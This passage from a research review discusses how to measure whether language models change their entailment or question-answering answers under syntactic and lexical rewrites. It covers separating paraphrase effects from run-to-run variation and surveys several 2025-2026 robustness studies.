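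Although these rates are low, they can distort flip rates, many of which are also low. If 3.3% of answers are unusable, independently for the original and the rewrite, exactly one of the two is unusable in 2 × 0.033 × 0.967 = 6.4% of pairs. Counting these pairs as flips would add about six points to the flip rate, nearly as much as RoBERTa's flip rate on PaRTE. It is better to report unusable answers separately and calculate the flip rate from pairs with two valid labels.

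In *NEPSEE*, Claude labelled sentences in batches of 40 to 60, while the other models received one at a time. Batching would spoil a paraphrase test because a model given the original and the rewrite together can make its answers match.

A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can avoid unusable answers by taking the most probable option as the model's answer. However, an option's probability depends on its wording. In an ecology question from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), "parasite-host" had a log-probability of −4.2 and "parasitism" had −0.5. The more natural wording was enough to change the model's answer. Madaan and colleagues avoided comparing the probabilities of differently worded options by having models choose a letter instead.

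### Separating the rewrite from simply asking again

Suppose a model labels an original pair entailment in 90% of runs and neutral in 10%. For the rewritten pair, the figures are 70% and 30%.

| Answers compared | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|
| Two answers to the original | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| Two answers to the rewrite | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 |
| One answer to each | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 |

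When a model is asked about the original and the paraphrase once each, its two answers differ 34% of the time. But when it is asked about the same version twice, its answers differ 30% of the time, averaged over the two versions, so the paraphrase accounts for only four of the 34 percentage points.

In general, let p_c be the probability of label c for the original and q_c its probability for the rewrite. The excess flip rate is

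(1 − Σ p_c q_c) − ½ [(1 − Σ p_c²) + (1 − Σ q_c²)] = ½ Σ (p_c − q_c)².

This measure is zero only if the rewrite leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, the measure's average over the seed pairs is the ordinary flip rate.

A researcher can estimate it as follows:

1. Fix the model version, instruction, examples, reasoning setting and temperature, and send each pair in a separate request.
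2. Ask about the original twice and the rewrite twice, with all requests in random order, so that any change in the service during the test affects both versions.
3. Calculate how often two answers to the same wording differ. This is the repeat rate.
4. Compare each answer to the original with each answer to the rewrite, which gives four comparisons per seed pair, and calculate how often they differ.
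5. Subtract the repeat rate from this figure.

A researcher can estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce by shuffling the four answers within each seed pair many times and repeating the calculation each time. Two answers per wording are enough for an average over hundreds of seed pairs, but identifying which pairs are sensitive to the rewrite needs more answers per wording. The excess can also look misleadingly small, since a 20-point shift in probability produced an excess of only four points in the example. With 20 or 30 answers per wording, a researcher could report how often the most common label changes as well.

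The same procedure applies to the lexical rewrites and twins in the four-condition design. With 700 seed pairs, four conditions, two answers and two instructions, the test requires 11,200 short requests.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable output, which reduces the variation between repeats but may not remove it. Madur did this for three of five models and still saw some variation. A temperature of zero also hides how close the decision was, because a shift in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% can change the output.

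Models also remain sensitive to wording at temperature zero. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) audited ethical decisions by 23 models and reports an average variation score of 0.67 with ordinary sampling and 0.80 at temperature zero. This is not good evidence of an increase (p = 0.875), though the paper takes it as a sign that randomness partly hides the models' sensitivity. The reworded questions also included changes of polarity as well as construction.

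Madur's results show why the repeat rate matters. He tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten pairs of paraphrased moral scenarios, with and without reasoning. The models changed their verdict between paraphrases in only six of these 100 comparisons. But across three repeats of the same prompt, they also changed their verdict on zero to seven of 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting. The six changes could therefore be ordinary variation, and ten pairs are too few to show that the models are stable.

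Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, separated the effect of changing a statement's construction from the variation between repeated runs. They turned political statements into passives, clefts and phrases such as "make a request", and had four open models rate their agreement from 1 to 7, with 30 answers per prompt. For Gemma-3-4B, repeating a prompt typically moved the rating by 0.24 to 0.42 points, while changing the construction moved it by 0.63 to 1.23. For Gemma-3-12B, changing the construction moved the rating by 0.53 to 0.92 points, with similar variation between repeats.

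This is good evidence that sentence construction affects these small models' answers. It is less clear how much of the effect is error, because a cleft can imply that nothing else fits the description, so a person might reasonably rate it differently from the original sentence.

### Test items in the training data

SNLI has been public since 2015, so its test pairs and their labels may be in a language model's training data. A model that has memorised the label of an original pair but has to infer the label of the rewrite will seem to have trouble with the new construction.

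Madaan and colleagues looked for contamination by training Llama-style models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch, so that they knew the training data. They marked test items that shared eight-token sequences with that data, then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the unmarked items. Contamination made practically no difference to accuracy on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. Many SNLI and MultiNLI items overlapped with the training data, probably because their premises come from public sources, but seeing a premise does not reveal the label.

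The result does not cover models with unknown training data, and a search for eight matching tokens may miss some of SNLI's short hypotheses. Writing new seed pairs is safer. A researcher who has to use existing pairs can compare the syntactic rewrite with the lexical rewrite, since neither matches the text the model may have memorised. If accuracy falls equally on both, memorisation is a possible cause. A larger fall on the syntactic rewrite is harder to explain by memorisation.

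### Synonyms and syntax on question-answering benchmarks

The largest recent comparison of lexical and syntactic rewrites, a February 2026 study by Kostić and colleagues, covers 23 models on three question-answering benchmarks, none of which tests entailment. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, SQuAD has questions to be answered from a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA has questions about clinical cases.

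For the syntactic version, a program parsed each sentence and checked which of eight transformations its grammatical relations allowed. Besides changes of voice and the dative alternation, these were:

- **Extraposition**, which moves a clause to the end of the sentence, or the reverse. It requires a clause as the subject, as in "That he left is odd", which becomes "It is odd that he left."
- **Wh-movement**, which moves a question word to the front, or the reverse. It requires a question word that is not the subject.

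If several transformations were possible, the program chose one at random. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote the sentence. It also made the lexical version by replacing words with synonyms. Every tested model answered at temperature zero without examples.

The average losses on MMLU were 7.72 points for the lexical version and 1.64 for the syntactic one. The table shows a selection of models, in percent and percentage points. The last column divides the lexical loss by the number of points the model scored above 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options.

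| Model | Original accuracy | Lexical loss | Syntactic loss | Lexical loss as share of score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 21 |

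Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence. The lexical version of their question about Maslow's hierarchy of needs gives a reason to doubt this. It renamed the theory "Ladder of necessities", which may have changed the meaning, and turned "Expectancy-value", another established name, into "Anticipation-benefit", although Llama had been instructed to keep specialist terms.

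The results on SQuAD suggest that this matters. There, Kostić and colleagues told Llama not to change the words of the correct answer in the passage, and the two kinds of rewrite lowered F1 by similar amounts, on average 3.38 points for lexical rewrites and 2.72 for syntactic ones. SQuAD is a different task, so changed answer options may not explain the whole gap on MMLU. Repeating the MMLU test with synonyms only in the questions would show how much of the gap they explain.

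Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewrites and no separate figure for questions that a syntactic rule changed. If unchanged questions stayed in the test, they would make the syntactic loss look smaller. Both averages are net changes in accuracy, which can hide answers that flipped in opposite directions.

Their finding that larger models are less robust on MMLU is doubtful too. A weak model's accuracy can't fall far because it is already close to chance. On lexical rewrites, the eight models with at least 80% accuracy lost 15% to 17% of their score above chance, while the eight with between 50% and 70% accuracy lost 17% to 24%. By this measure, the stronger models were somewhat more robust. But the 23 models do not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

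### Other tests of paraphrase and syntax

In a July 2026 study, Faghih and colleagues measured how often paraphrasing changed whether a model answered individual questions correctly. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered 38.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across wordings, but its original and majority answers received different grades on 13.9% of the questions. The figure was 9.1% on TruthfulQA and 4.9% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. The paraphrases were free to change both words and syntax, so these results do not show which mattered. Among the Qwen 3 models, larger size and step-by-step reasoning both made answers more consistent.

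*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Qwen-2.5-7B on 1,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, before and after strictly syntactic rewrites. The rewrites switched between active and passive, inserted relative clauses, or moved adjuncts, which are optional phrases such as "in the morning". Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.3%, and the model changed its answer on 8.1% of the questions. The net loss of 3.9 points means between 39 and 60 of the roughly 81 changed answers went from right to wrong.

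Adding a component that attends to parse trees cut the share of answers that changed under syntactic rewrites to 1.7%, compared with 9.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence for tree attention than Liu and colleagues had in 2016, because the test measures stability under these rewrites directly. But it covers one fairly small model and does not include twins, so the component may have made the model less sensitive to syntax in general.

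In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) asked whether people and models can use a new verb, "blorked", in the passive after seeing it only in the active. In the first experiment, the verb's subjects were always white things and its objects red things, a pattern that fits no existing English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, a pattern that fits a few rare verbs such as "shelter".

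People placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones, but all the models did worse on the passives. In the third experiment, the sentences described humans "blorking" beverages, so the made-up verb could mean something like "drink". BERT did equally well on both constructions and Llama 3.2 1B did better on passives, but GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B still did worse on them. Wilson and Frank conclude that the models extend a verb to the passive by analogy with verbs of similar meaning, while people can do so from form alone.

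Wilson and Frank excluded 38 of 118 human participants, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern well enough in training. They also used small models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on the new verb instead of prompting them. The result is therefore weak evidence about large prompted models, but it suggests a useful test for them. A model that applies the passive as a general rule should judge that "The nurse blorked the doctor" entails "The doctor was blorked by the nurse" but not "The nurse was blorked by the doctor."

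### Entailment tests of recent models

No study appears to have measured how often a large language model from 2025 or 2026 changes its label after a syntactic rewrite of an SNLI-style pair. The closest studies measure accuracy on unchanged pairs or test changes to content words.

Madaan and colleagues tested models from 2024 on the original pairs. With examples in the prompt, the best reached 80% to 90% accuracy on some of the datasets, but none exceeded 70% on the third round of ANLI. They read 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had labelled incorrectly and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise is that Cuba could be annexed but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but 31 of 100 annotators chose neutral, as the model did.

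As models improve, disputed pairs probably make up a larger share of their errors, which is another reason to choose seed pairs that the annotators agreed on.

*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) uses a control that can replace the hypothesis-only classifier when researchers prompt a model instead of training it. The control swaps every premise for an unrelated true statement, "Right adjoints preserve limits". Four newer models correctly labelled almost all of the 279 pairs neutral, so they were not choosing labels from the hypothesis alone, although its wording could still influence them when the premise is relevant. The study also swapped premise and hypothesis in pairs labelled contradiction. This should not change the label, but about one in ten labels changed.

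In the most recent study to measure consistency on entailment, from November 2026, Mikami and Yanaka had GPT-5.1 replace the content words in Japanese sentence pairs while keeping the inference the same, much as MERGE does in English. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 85.1%, and it gave two versions of the same pair the same label 92.7% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was almost as consistent, at 91.6%, but its accuracy was only 52.2%, because it answered "yes" to most pairs.

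GPT-5.2 did much worse on pairs that depend on a presupposition. For example, "Taro might have come too" presupposes that someone else came but leaves open whether Taro did. On 1,057 such pairs, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 41.5% and its agreement was 78.3%, so its high overall consistency does not extend to every kind of inference. GPT-5.2 was no longer among the strongest models by the time the study appeared.

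One part of the study comes close to testing syntactic paraphrase. Japanese can express "Only Taro came" with the particle *dake* and an ordinary verb, or with *shika* and a negated verb. Mikami and Yanaka compared the internal representations of such sentences in five open models, including Llama-3.1-70B. On average, the *shika* sentence was closer to "Taro did not come", which contradicts it, than to the *dake* sentence, which has the same meaning. The differences in cosine similarity were small, between 0.003 and 0.028, where identical directions score 1. Despite these differences in representation, the larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B, generally labelled the *shika* pairs correctly.
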